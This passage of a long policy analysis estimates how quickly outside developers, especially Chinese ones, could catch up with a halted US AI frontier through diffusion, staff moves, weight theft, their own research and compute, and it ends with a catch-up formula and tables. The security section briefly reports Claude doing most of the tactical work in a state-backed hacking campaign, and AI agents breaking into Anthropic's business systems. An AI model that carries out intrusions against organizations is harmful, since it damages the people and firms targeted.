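Even total transparency doesn't give outsiders 100 percent of the progress, because some of it comes from large datasets that would stay inside. Redaction lowers the share by only 20 points, since researchers can remember a method and take it outside. The group calls these figures very rough and says its members aren't security experts.

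It gives several reasons for preferring full publication within such a deal. Independent scientists could check a company's safety claims, so governments wouldn't have to rely on the company's own staff. Many more people could work on making the strongest models safe. Cheating would be harder because anyone could examine the records. Companies would also have much less incentive to look for risky new methods, since their rivals would see any success immediately.

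The plan also deliberately lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, so that no company or country can use its lead to dominate the rest. An international deal differs most from a partial pause here, because companies that catch up under the deal are still bound by its limits, while outsiders that catch up during a partial pause are free to go further. The same publications would help those outsiders catch up sooner. The AI Futures Project therefore advises the United States against publishing everything unilaterally, and would limit required publication at home to safety research.

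Cotra agrees that full transparency would make rules much easier to write and enforce. But she says it would wipe out very valuable company secrets and give up much of the American lead over China, so she expects governments to rely mainly on outside auditors. Auditors would suit a complete halt particularly well, because they could check, without publishing any research, that companies were using their chips only to serve customers.

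Even answers to safety questions can help a competitor. The companies in METR's review all said their models did not use designs that allow reasoning in a form people can't read. This is reassuring for safety, but outsiders also learn from it that they can reach the frontier without such designs. A coalition should worry less about disclosures like this if outsiders would learn the same things anyway. The AI Futures Project qualifies its own advice in the same way, since secrecy protects little if Chinese companies can steal the methods.

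## What moves with staff, leaks and theft

Some of what a developer keeps private gets out when staff change jobs, someone leaks a file, or a rival or foreign government steals it. A stolen model could end a coalition's lead within days, while a new recruit's knowledge might take half a year or more to improve an outsider's models.

### What weights, recipes and know-how are worth

A model's trained parameters, usually called its weights, are stored in a file of a few terabytes or more. In a study of how to protect weights, the research organization RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. These figures are old, but they show how much of the expense a thief avoids by stealing the weights.

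A Chinese developer that stole the best American weights, including unreleased ones, would close the whole gap of seven or eight months. If the Americans were still racing, they would start to rebuild their lead with their next model, but if they had halted, the Chinese developer could overtake them by training the stolen model further.

Written secrets include code, training recipes and notes on failed experiments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that stolen methods can improve several generations of models, while stolen weights provide only one. But methods are useful only to a recipient with the compute, data and engineers to apply them.

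Their figures allow a rough estimate in months. Better methods have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year, while the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold. Together these make a fifteenfold yearly gain. Because the gains multiply, the share that comes from methods is

ln 3 / ln 15 = 0.41

A complete set of the methods developed during a lead of seven or eight months would therefore be worth about three months. The outsider would also need a new training run, for which Epoch AI allows another three months. The estimate for the methods is too high if the outsider already knows some of them. It may be too low for recent methods, since the threefold figure comes from language models built before 2024.

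Know-how is what researchers remember, such as which ideas failed and how to rescue a training run that is going wrong. A few recruits can't remember everything, and each probably worked on only part of the model. If together they brought a third of the leader's unpublished methods, which is a guess, their new employer would gain about a month.

| What gets out | Worth to a developer seven or eight months behind | Soonest effect on its models |
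|---|---|---|
| Weights of the best model | The whole gap | Days or weeks, given enough chips |
| A complete set of written methods | About three months | After a new training run of about three months |
| What a few recruits remember | Perhaps one month | Half a year or more |

Methods are much harder to protect than weights. Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, compares a kilobyte of valuable text with two terabytes of weights, which is two billion times as much data. Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but many employees need to know the methods to do their jobs. Participants in a workshop for the later RAND study said that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak in a casual conversation.

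### Researchers who change employers

Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for lower prices in China. Epoch thinks this partly explains why the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

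Researchers move in both directions between rich and poor developers. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral in France, while the richest companies often hire from their rivals. Epoch gives examples rather than counts, so its evidence can't show how much know-how returning staff bring to Chinese companies.

China also depends less on people coming home than these comparisons suggest. Anthropic's head of national security told a Senate subcommittee that China's large domestic supply of researchers makes it less vulnerable than the United States to disruptions in the flow of talent between countries (Chhabra 2025, *Statement for the Record*). He also argued that China's main weakness is chips. A coalition that kept all its researchers would therefore slow Chinese developers only modestly.

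A company that hires staff from its rivals can still take a long time to catch up. Meta recruited heavily from rivals in the summer of 2025, but in April 2026 its Muse Spark model was still two to four months behind the frontier. Meta had plenty of chips, so a company with fewer would probably have needed longer.

A pause might push ambitious researchers toward outsiders, but this is conjecture, since no pause has lasted long enough to test it. OpenAI's halts in 2026 lasted about two weeks each. Some people join a frontier company to build the strongest models in the world, and a long halt would take that work away. Those who believe the danger is exaggerated would have the most reason to leave, and outsiders would have a strong reason to make them good offers.

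Most researchers who left paused companies would probably go to other American companies if any stayed out of the pause. An OpenAI researcher could join Meta without emigrating or taking a pay cut. Moving to China would usually mean both, although a halt would weaken one of the reasons Chinese researchers now stay in the United States. However, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies signed the letter asking for the tools to slow AI development, so many of them might be content to stay and work on safety for a year.

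A coalition could also pay people to stay. Dean assumes that about 1,000 employees at the leading American company have broad access to its methods. At $350,000 each, keeping them would cost $350 million a year, and more in practice because senior researchers earn far more than junior ones. That is a lot of money for perhaps a month of extra lead, but the company would want most of them back after the pause anyway.

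### Leaks and thefts on record

The best-known leak of model weights was of Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta offered it to approved researchers in late February 2023, and about a week later, in March, someone posted the weights publicly. Meta couldn't get them back. The leak gave many small developers a much better starting point, but it didn't bring anyone to the frontier, because OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 that same month. RAND also counts as a leak, with some hesitation, the January 2024 release of a Mistral model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4.

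In the main criminal case over AI trade secrets, a San Francisco jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers in 2022 and 2023. The conviction may deter others, but it came more than two years after the copying, too late to protect a lead of only months.

OpenAI found a recording device in one of its San Francisco offices around September 30, 2026 (TechSpot, *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room*, 2026). It told the FBI and dismissed an engineer, according to Lacsina in *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*. Officials say the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in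 OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and the case is still unresolved. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights.

That same month, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, eSecurity Planet reported in October. The intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations with Claude. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk. The episode is poor evidence about how hard the weights would be to steal, because a company can protect its models much better than its payroll.

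None of these cases involved a government taking the weights of a leading closed model. This is only mildly reassuring, since a successful spy agency would keep quiet and the victim might never notice. Participants in an expert discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) listed undetected compromise among their worries about AI companies.

Chinese developers may also have had little need to steal weights so far, because they could download good open models and distill American ones. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that three US agencies described this distillation as systematic. Once a halt stopped the American models on sale from improving, theft would become more attractive, just when the coalition most needed to prevent it.

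### How secure the developers are

The 2024 RAND study defined five security levels by the kind of attacker a company could probably keep out. Dean summarizes the resources behind each kind of attack.

| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop | Budget of one operation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Days |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Weeks |
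| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled insiders | Up to $1 million | Months |
| 4 | Leading spy agencies in their routine operations | Up to $10 million | About a year |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their highest-priority operations | Up to $1 billion | Several years |

A government that saw a halt as its chance to take the lead in AI might well make theft a top priority, so a coalition would ideally want level 5 security. The leading companies are well short of that. In April 2025, Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 and thought Google might be at level 3.

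Assessments since then have been slightly better. In *Security*, a talk published by the safety organization FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving toward level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. She stressed that companies don't publish this information. In the Federation of American Scientists' January 2026 account, experts were gloomier and thought many developers still had security closer to that of a startup or university.

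Developers have promised better security, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists protection of weights among the elements that the policies of 12 developers share. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that the market gives them too little reason to reach level 5, because each extra layer of security costs more than the last and much of the benefit goes to the public rather than the company paying for it. It also says that only governments can supply some of what is needed, including help against foreign infiltrators.

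The most detailed plan for level 5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose members include security engineers from frontier companies. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) aim to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could then adopt it within six months of deciding to. They say companies must start work on buildings, specialized hardware and staff vetting years ahead, because they can't add these quickly.

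Attackers are improving too. Chhabra describes a September 2025 campaign by Chinese state-sponsored hackers who used Claude against about 30 organizations, including large technology companies. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. RAND set its attacker budgets before such tools existed, so a group with less money may now be able to carry out an operation that once took a level 4 budget.

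### Using a pause to improve security

Parrack argues that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal most of it overnight, and that slowing down would give companies time to prevent this. According to the AI Futures Project, slowing down while rushing to improve security could leave the United States further ahead once AI becomes superhuman. Slowing down means there is less worth stealing until the protection is ready. Companies that race may build superhuman models before they can protect them, and China could have the same models soon afterward.

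Strict security would also reduce productivity less during a halt, because companies would already have stopped trying to improve their models. At the highest security levels, researchers may have to work in isolated buildings, accept limits on travel and know only part of what their colleagues are doing. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that these measures would hurt productivity but disagreed about whether they were worth it.

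Unreleased models would be especially easy to protect during a halt. A company can't fully isolate the weights of a model it sells, because customers need access to the model. But it could move its strongest unreleased models to isolated machines and let only a few safety researchers use them. A thief who got the released weights would then still be a few months behind the strongest models.

In Dean's scenario, going from security level 3 to level 5 takes about 12 months with top-priority government help. The AI Futures Project expects China to need about the same time to catch up after a halt. Companies starting from level 2 or 3 today would therefore finish securing their models at about the time Chinese developers no longer needed to steal them. A slowdown could allow more time for this work if the leaders still moved fast enough to stay ahead.

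But a halt also gives thieves more time to go after the same model. Under Dean's definition, a company meets a security level if it has a 95 percent chance of keeping its weights safe from the corresponding attackers for two months. That leaves a 5 percent chance of theft. If the risk is the same in every two-month period, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 percent.

The next table applies the same calculation to weaker security, assuming that outsiders would catch up in 12 months without theft and immediately with it.

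| Chance of theft in any two months | Chance of theft within 12 months | Average time before an outsider reaches the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 10.3 months |
| 20% | 74% | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 98% | 2.8 months |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, but the table shows that a halt with poor security could lose much of its value even if outsiders' own research is slow.

The objection is weaker than it first appears, though, because racing replaces each model with a better one, so a spy who gets in after a year of racing finds something more valuable than a spy who gets in after a year-long halt. A theft also saves an outsider less work as the halt goes on, from almost a year's work in the first month to only about a month's in the eleventh.

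The objection is stronger for methods. While companies race, they keep replacing their methods, so some secrets soon go out of date. During a halt, the methods that staff already know remain the best available, and new security measures can't make people forget them. Dean assumes, based on the rough record of spies on the Manhattan Project, that about five in every 1,000 employees with access are passing on secrets.

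Improving security before a halt delays outsiders far more than improving it during one. Suppose a company has a 20 percent chance of theft every two months and can cut this to 5 percent. Doing so six months into the halt raises the average time before an outsider reaches the frontier from 6.6 months to 7.2, while doing so before the halt begins raises it to 10.3. The early months matter most because a theft then would eliminate nearly all of the time the coalition has before an outsider catches up.

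Companies may not improve their security unprompted, because they would keep little of the benefit. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the highest security level, and a government that wanted the option of a halt could start one now. The government could also make better security a condition of building stronger models, so that companies unable to protect their next model would have to slow down until they could.

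## What outsiders can do with their own research and chips

Once an outsider has learned all it can from the leaders' models, methods and former employees, it has to close the rest of the gap through its own research. During a halt this would be the slowest part of catching up, because outsiders get less help from the leaders as the capability gap narrows. Epoch AI describes three ways for a developer short of compute to do more with what it has: inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods, and distillation. Only invention could take an outsider past the frontier, since the other two depend on someone else being ahead. An outsider with a strong research program would soon pass a halted frontier, while one with a weak program might stay just below it for a long time.

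According to Anthropic, Chinese developers have talented researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, so how fast they could progress on their own depends largely on how many chips they can get.

### What research uses compute for

AI companies spend more compute on experiments than on training the models they release. Many ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one, and developers often can't tell which ideas will still help without training a fairly large model.

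The reverse also happens. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for "mixture of experts," a design in which each token passes through only part of the model. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run of 10^20 operations, but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25 operations, about the size of the larger runs of 2023. A developer that could run only small experiments would see a 10 percent improvement and might reasonably drop the idea.

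This matters for China because a country with far less compute can still gather enough chips for one very large training run. Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute between the best US and Chinese models has grown, though not dramatically. It is harder to find enough chips for the many experiments that developers use to decide what to put into the large run. A Chinese company can skip some of these experiments if it already knows from American products which approach works, but near the frontier it would have to run its own.

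### How large the compute gap is

Parrack, of the research organization Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 percent of capacity and China 12 percent, a ratio of 6.4 to 1. Dan Wang puts the ratio at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one and growing. Smuggling makes these figures uncertain, because nobody has a reliable count of the American chips in China.

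The gap between individual companies can be much smaller. Parrack puts one leading US company at about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. That is consistent with his ninefold gap between the countries if the Chinese company's share of its country's chips is about 2.6 times the American company's share (9 ÷ 3.5). Epoch AI's tenfold gap compares Anthropic's spending with that of MiniMax and Zhipu, which are small even by Chinese standards. The 3.5 figure is more useful for analyzing a pause because the outsider most likely to reach the frontier first is one with a lot of chips.

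Spending plans suggest the gap will widen. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in one year, an average of more than $160 billion each. That is about nine times Alibaba's rate, although some of the American money will go to things other than AI.

### How much faster more compute makes research

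A company with 3.5 times the compute doesn't do research 3.5 times as fast. It can run 3.5 times as many experiments this month, but it can't use next month's results to choose them, and some of the extra experiments will test the same ideas. Parrack guesses that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both companies have equally capable models. If research speed rises as a fixed power of compute, the exponent λ follows:

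3.5^λ = 1.9, so λ = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 = 0.51

Research speed would then grow roughly with the square root of compute, so doubling research speed would take about four times as many chips. The next table shows how much the answer changes with the exponent on compute.

| Exponent | Research speed with 3.5 times the compute | Research speed with 9 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
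| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 3.0 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 4.7 times |
| 1 (no loss from working in parallel) | 3.5 times | 9 times |

Parrack's figure implies that the Chinese company could progress at about 53 percent of the American company's speed without any help. That is hard to reconcile with the forecast of a twelve-month catch-up, from which Gan inferred that China's own research supplies only about 20 percent of its progress. If speed scales with the square root of compute, an outsider would progress at 20 percent of the leader's speed only if the leader had 25 times its compute.

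Part of the disagreement comes from Parrack's assumption of equally capable models, but American companies now have better AI to help with their research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR also found that AI doing research probably explains most of the increase. If the whole doubling came from AI and Chinese developers got none of it, their unaided speed would fall from 53 percent of the American speed to about 26 percent.

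Chinese developers do get some of that help, both from their own models and from American ones, which Anthropic says they use as research tools. So a quarter to a half of the leaders' recent speed seems a fair range for the strongest Chinese developer working alone. That is faster than Gan's inference suggests, and such a developer could catch up sooner than a coalition planning around the 20 percent figure would expect.

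### Doing more with fewer chips

Developers short of compute have a strong incentive to use it well. They can also take risks that a richer company would avoid, because a new design that fails costs much less in a small training run than in a huge one. DeepSeek was in this position when it developed its methods for saving memory and for reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that efficiency can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed most of the major advances, including transformer-based language models, the laws that predict how models improve with scale, and reasoning models. Rich companies can pay for the best researchers and test ideas at full scale.

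Copying helps rich companies too. Epoch AI cites an economic study in which a 10 percent rise in research spending by companies working on similar technology raised a company's own market value by 2 to 3 percent. If the same relationship held for a tenfold difference in spending, market value would differ by a factor of 1.6 to 2, well short of ten. Market value is a crude measure of AI capability, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but it would have to be very misleading for copying to be enough. Distillation would narrow the gap without closing it, though Epoch AI doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would change this conclusion.

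This argument is about whether a poor developer can compete with rich ones that keep improving their models. If both sides use the same new method, the rich company keeps its tenfold advantage, so Epoch AI looks for savings that favor the poor company. In a halt, the rich company would stop using new methods to build stronger models, so any improvement would bring the outsider closer. A tenfold disadvantage would delay the outsider but not stop it from catching up.

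More of Epoch AI's argument still applies in a slowdown. The leaders would keep adopting new methods, though more slowly, and an outsider with few chips might never quite catch up.

### What could change the gap during a pause

Chinese developers have relied heavily on foreign chips, so their compute depends partly on US policy. Before November 2026, US law restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not the remote use of chips in other countries. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centers.

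The rule that took effect on November 19 targets this practice worldwide. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it applies to data centers that provide significant compute to any company with its headquarters or parent company in China. Operators can't avoid it by splitting the work among several linked sites. The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-owned customers. Data centers already serving Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a license, so some Chinese developers could lose rented compute that month.

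Nvidia had already begun to limit such rentals. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that in early November the company was requiring its overseas partners to have at least 51 percent non-Chinese customers.

Smuggling is harder to stop. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment, that would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips.

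Part of their evidence comes from customs records. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. Servers that pass through a third country appear only in the Chinese figures, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them. Many of those servers are ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China. But shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia in 2026 had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which Nanos and colleagues think only AI servers could explain. They count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026.

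Prices suggest that the chips are getting scarce. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in late November, sellers in Shenzhen were offering servers with Nvidia's banned B300 chips for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price. At those prices, a Chinese developer would get only a fifth or a sixth as much compute for its money as a US buyer. Anyone who can pay can still find a supplier, though, and Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

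China can't replace these chips quickly with its own. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps that projects Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it can't sell them to China. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, will have lower yields and worse chips through 2027 and 2028, and that China will still need some smuggled chips and wafers. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years but is less sure after that. A one-year pause would therefore end before Chinese factories made much difference, but a five-year pause might not.

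A change of policy in Washington could work much faster. In October 2025, the US government was reportedly considering letting Nvidia sell China the B30A, a chip with half the performance of the B300 at half the price, so buyers could get the same compute for the same money by buying twice as many. IFP's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) calculated that the B30A would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China in limited quantities. If a government approved such sales while holding its own companies back, it would shorten its own pause.

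AI that speeds up research could widen or narrow the gap, depending on who uses it. If no one halts, the company with the most chips can run the most AI systems as researchers. Epoch AI expects this to increase American companies' lead even if the compute gap stays the same. In a halt, American companies would stop using AI to build stronger models, while the outsider would continue, using models that improved every few months.

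### Anthropic's 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's estimate that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 depends on cutting Chinese developers off from smuggled chips, overseas chips and American models. Anthropic cites a study that found the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector under tighter restrictions. It expects the advantage to compound, because more compute allows more experiments, which yield methods that use compute more efficiently. Models will soon do much of this research themselves.

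Critics of export controls reply that scarcity forces Chinese companies to invent better methods and build their own chips. Epoch AI's evidence on methods mostly favors Anthropic. Anthropic can also point to Huawei's small and falling share of chips, and to a Chinese cloud executive who denied that buying American chips would slow the country's efforts to make its own, though that executive would benefit from being allowed to buy them.

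The upper end of the range is hard to reach because a lag can't grow by more than one month per month, and Chinese developers were seven or eight months behind in December 2026, counting unreleased models. The lag would reach 12 months by the end of 2027 if they progressed at about two-thirds of the American pace, and 24 months by the end of 2028 if they progressed at about one-third of that pace for two years. With only their own research, they could probably progress at a quarter to a half of the American pace, so a 24-month lead would require the United States to block almost everything they now learn from its companies. A 12-month lead looks achievable if the November rule works and companies get better at stopping distillation.

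Even then, 12 months would be only the lag, and catching up could take longer, because the measures that increased the lag would also leave Chinese developers with fewer chips and less help during a halt. Anthropic proposed these measures as a way to win a race, but they would also reduce the ground lost during a temporary pause, so they could be worth more to a government considering one than the 12-month figure suggests.

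### Compute as the real American advantage

Parrack argues that the public debate has focused on American companies' research lead when their compute lead matters more. They are only months ahead in research but years ahead in compute, and slowing down uses up only the research lead. If China caught up in research, the United States would still have nine times as much compute when it resumed.

A leading US company could hold its position with only part of its compute. By Parrack's figures, it could match its Chinese counterpart's research with about 29 percent of its compute, if their models were equally capable. With 57 percent, it would have twice as much research compute as the Chinese company and would progress about 1.4 times as fast. It could use the remaining compute for safety, security and customers.

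*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how a government might enforce such a change. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check. In the paper's example, a company cuts research on stronger models from 64 percent of its compute to 19 percent. The share for customers rises from 19 percent to 51 percent, and the share for other research, such as safety, rises from 4 percent to 11 percent. By the square-root rule, research on stronger models would continue at a little over half its former speed after losing 70 percent of its compute. The same exponent that makes a compute advantage less valuable in a race also makes cutting compute less effective at slowing research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by about a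 year.

The redirected compute would still be useful when the slowdown ended. Extra sales could pay for more chips, and a company could switch its machines back to research much faster than an outsider could build new data centers. If the outsider had gone past the halted frontier by three months of its own progress, a leader that resumed at 1.9 times the outsider's speed would close the gap by 0.9 months of that progress each month and catch up in a little over three months.

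Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't. If the leading US company has a fifth of American compute, its 3.5-fold advantage over the largest Chinese developer would shrink to 1.8-fold against a project that used every AI chip in China. If it has only a tenth, the Chinese project would have slightly more compute. Pooling everything would leave no chips to serve Chinese companies' customers, and engineers would struggle to make different kinds of chips in distant data centers work as one system. But a partly pooled project could progress considerably faster than any Chinese company does now.

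Parrack's figures are somewhat reassuring for the United States as a whole. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left over as China (8.5 units to 0.5). It could use that compute to run AI workers throughout the economy and several AI defenders for each attacker. If three US companies each matched the Chinese effort separately, the ratio would still be 15. This advantage would not restore the lead in research unless US companies could combine their compute or at least divide the work. A coalition that had already agreed on a pause would have a head start on arranging this.

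Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is slowing down. Smuggling shows that they already fail in part, and the chips that have entered China will stay there. If US companies shut down most of their machines and stopped ordering new ones, Nvidia would have unsold chips and a strong reason to lobby for permission to sell them to China. Moving compute from research to customers, as Larsen and Dean propose, would instead keep American demand for chips high. A government could also make the pause conditional on the controls and end it if they lapsed.

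Parrack's third possibility is that the United States could lose its lead by accident and China could pull ahead. If the coalition noticed a small mistake early, it could make up for it by resuming at nearly twice the speed. But the factor of 1.9 holds only between companies with equally capable models. An outsider that was ahead would have AI that was better at research, and if AI was doing most of the research by then, that could cancel the coalition's advantage in chips. A three-month deficit might then be too large to make up.

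For this reason, the compute advantage is a better argument for slowing down while still ahead than for halting until someone catches up. The advantage also addresses only part of the danger. Nine times as many AI workers would help the United States compete with China and defend its networks, but they would help much less if a Chinese developer built a system it couldn't control.

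## Calculating the catch-up time

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that China was four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up after a US halt. The group attributed the difference to China's dependence on American models and algorithms but gave no calculation showing how that dependence would extend four to eight months to twelve. It also concluded that the United States would gain at most a year or so by slowing down on its own, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

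The estimate of the lead is easy to defend, because Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The one-year catch-up estimate needs more support. Gan's formula connects the two figures and also gives the catch-up time for other lags and degrees of dependence on the leader.

### From the follower's speed to a number of months

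The formula uses three quantities:

- G is the capability gap, the distance between the follower and the frontier. G₀ is the gap on the day the leader halts.
- a is the follower's own research, the capability it would gain each month without any help from the leader.
- d is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month.

The follower's speed is then a + dG.

A convenient unit of capability is the progress the leader made in a month before it stopped. A follower with a six-month lag has a gap of 6, and if it was keeping pace with the leader, its speed was 1. Suppose diffusion supplied 80 percent of that speed and the follower's own research supplied the rest. Then a = 0.2, and because diffusion supplied 0.8 at a gap of 6, d = 0.8 / 6 = 0.133. The example of two runners joined by an elastic cord uses the same proportions.

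Gan finds the catch-up time by solving for the gap. Following the speed gives the same answer a little more simply:

1. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks each month by the follower's speed, v = a + dG.
2. Each unit by which the gap shrinks takes d off the speed. The speed therefore falls at the rate dv, which means it decays exponentially: v = (a + dG₀)e^(−dt) after t months.
3. The follower draws level when G = 0. Diffusion has then stopped, and the speed has fallen to a.
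4. Setting (a + dG₀)e^(−dT) equal to a and solving for T gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + dG₀/a) / d

In the example, the follower's speed falls from 1 to 0.2, so T = ln 5 / 0.133, or about 12 months. Most of that time is spent closing the later part of the gap. The follower closes the first three units in 3.8 months, and the last unit alone also takes 3.8 months.

For a follower that was keeping pace, the formula can also be written with the diffusion share p in place of a and d:

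T = lag × ln(1 / (1 − p)) / p

Catch-up time is therefore the lag multiplied by a number that depends only on p. When p is 80 percent, the multiplier is 2.0, so a four-month lag gives a catch-up time of eight months, and an eight-month lag gives 16 months.

### How much depends on the diffusion share

The figures in the next table come from putting a six-month lag and five diffusion shares into the formula. Neither Gan nor the AI Futures Project published them. The last two columns show the results if the coalition halves diffusion, or ends it completely, on the day it halts.

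| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | a | d | Catch-up time (months) | If d halves at the halt | If diffusion ends at the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.050 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.083 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 12.0 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.133 | 12.1 | 16.5 | 30.0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.150 | 15.4 | 22.7 | 60.0 |

Catch-up time rises slowly with diffusion at first, then steeply. Going from no diffusion to 50 percent adds only 2.3 months, while going from 80 to 90 percent adds 3.3. Someone who thinks Chinese developers get half their progress from the United States should therefore expect catch-up to take not much longer than the lag. It would take twice as long as the lag only if they depended very heavily on US progress.

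Close observers disagree about which row of the table fits China. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress and that its effect has been oversold. If the other channels are just as weak, the 30 percent row may be about right. *America First* considers the opposite possibility, that Chinese progress follows American progress, in which case the share would be near 100 percent and China would almost never catch up. The essay calls for regularly measuring how much of each non-American release derives from public American capabilities, which would be very close to p in the formula.

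What tilmanr and Schaeffer call US-derived capability would overstate the diffusion share, because it includes smuggled chips. In the formula, those belong in a.

Countermeasures gain the most time against a follower that depends most on the leader. As the halving column shows, halving diffusion gains less than a month at a share of 30 percent and more than four months at 80 percent. By Gan's rule for small changes, a 10 percent cut in the follower's own research and a 10 percent cut in diffusion gain the same amount of time when catch-up time is twice the lag. In the 80 percent row, where this is the case, each gains about 0.6 months.

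He tests larger cuts in a fuller version of the model, in which research speeds up as AI improves and compute grows. Halving diffusion, a stand-in for better security, raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. He uses two stand-ins for chip controls. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises the time to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity raises it to 13.3. Halving diffusion adds less time here than in the table, mainly because the follower's own research accelerates as it catches up, which makes up for part of the lost diffusion.

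### Why the formula doesn't confirm the one-year estimate

Gan fitted the diffusion share to the AI Futures Project's figures. The constant-speed formula gives 80 percent and his fuller version gives 81 percent, a result he calls model-implied. Citing either the 81 percent or the year as evidence for the other would be circular.

The inferred diffusion share is also very sensitive to the length of the lead. With the catch-up time held at 12 months, Gan gets a share of 94 percent for a four-month lead, 80 percent for six months and 58 percent for eight. All three leads are within the AI Futures Project's range, so China's own research could account for 6 to 42 percent of its progress without contradicting the original estimate.

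The formula can show what someone has to believe to accept the year, and some independent evidence can be compared with those assumptions. In Gan's fuller version, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. Research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so a developer would reach that speed with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Parrack estimates that China has about 11 percent as much AI compute as the United States, and that a leading Chinese company has about 29 percent as much as its American counterpart.

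Gan also runs cases in which the follower's own research replaces some of the diffusion, with the lag still at six months and the follower's initial speed unchanged.

| Diffusion share | Own research, as a share of the leader's at equal capability | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 |
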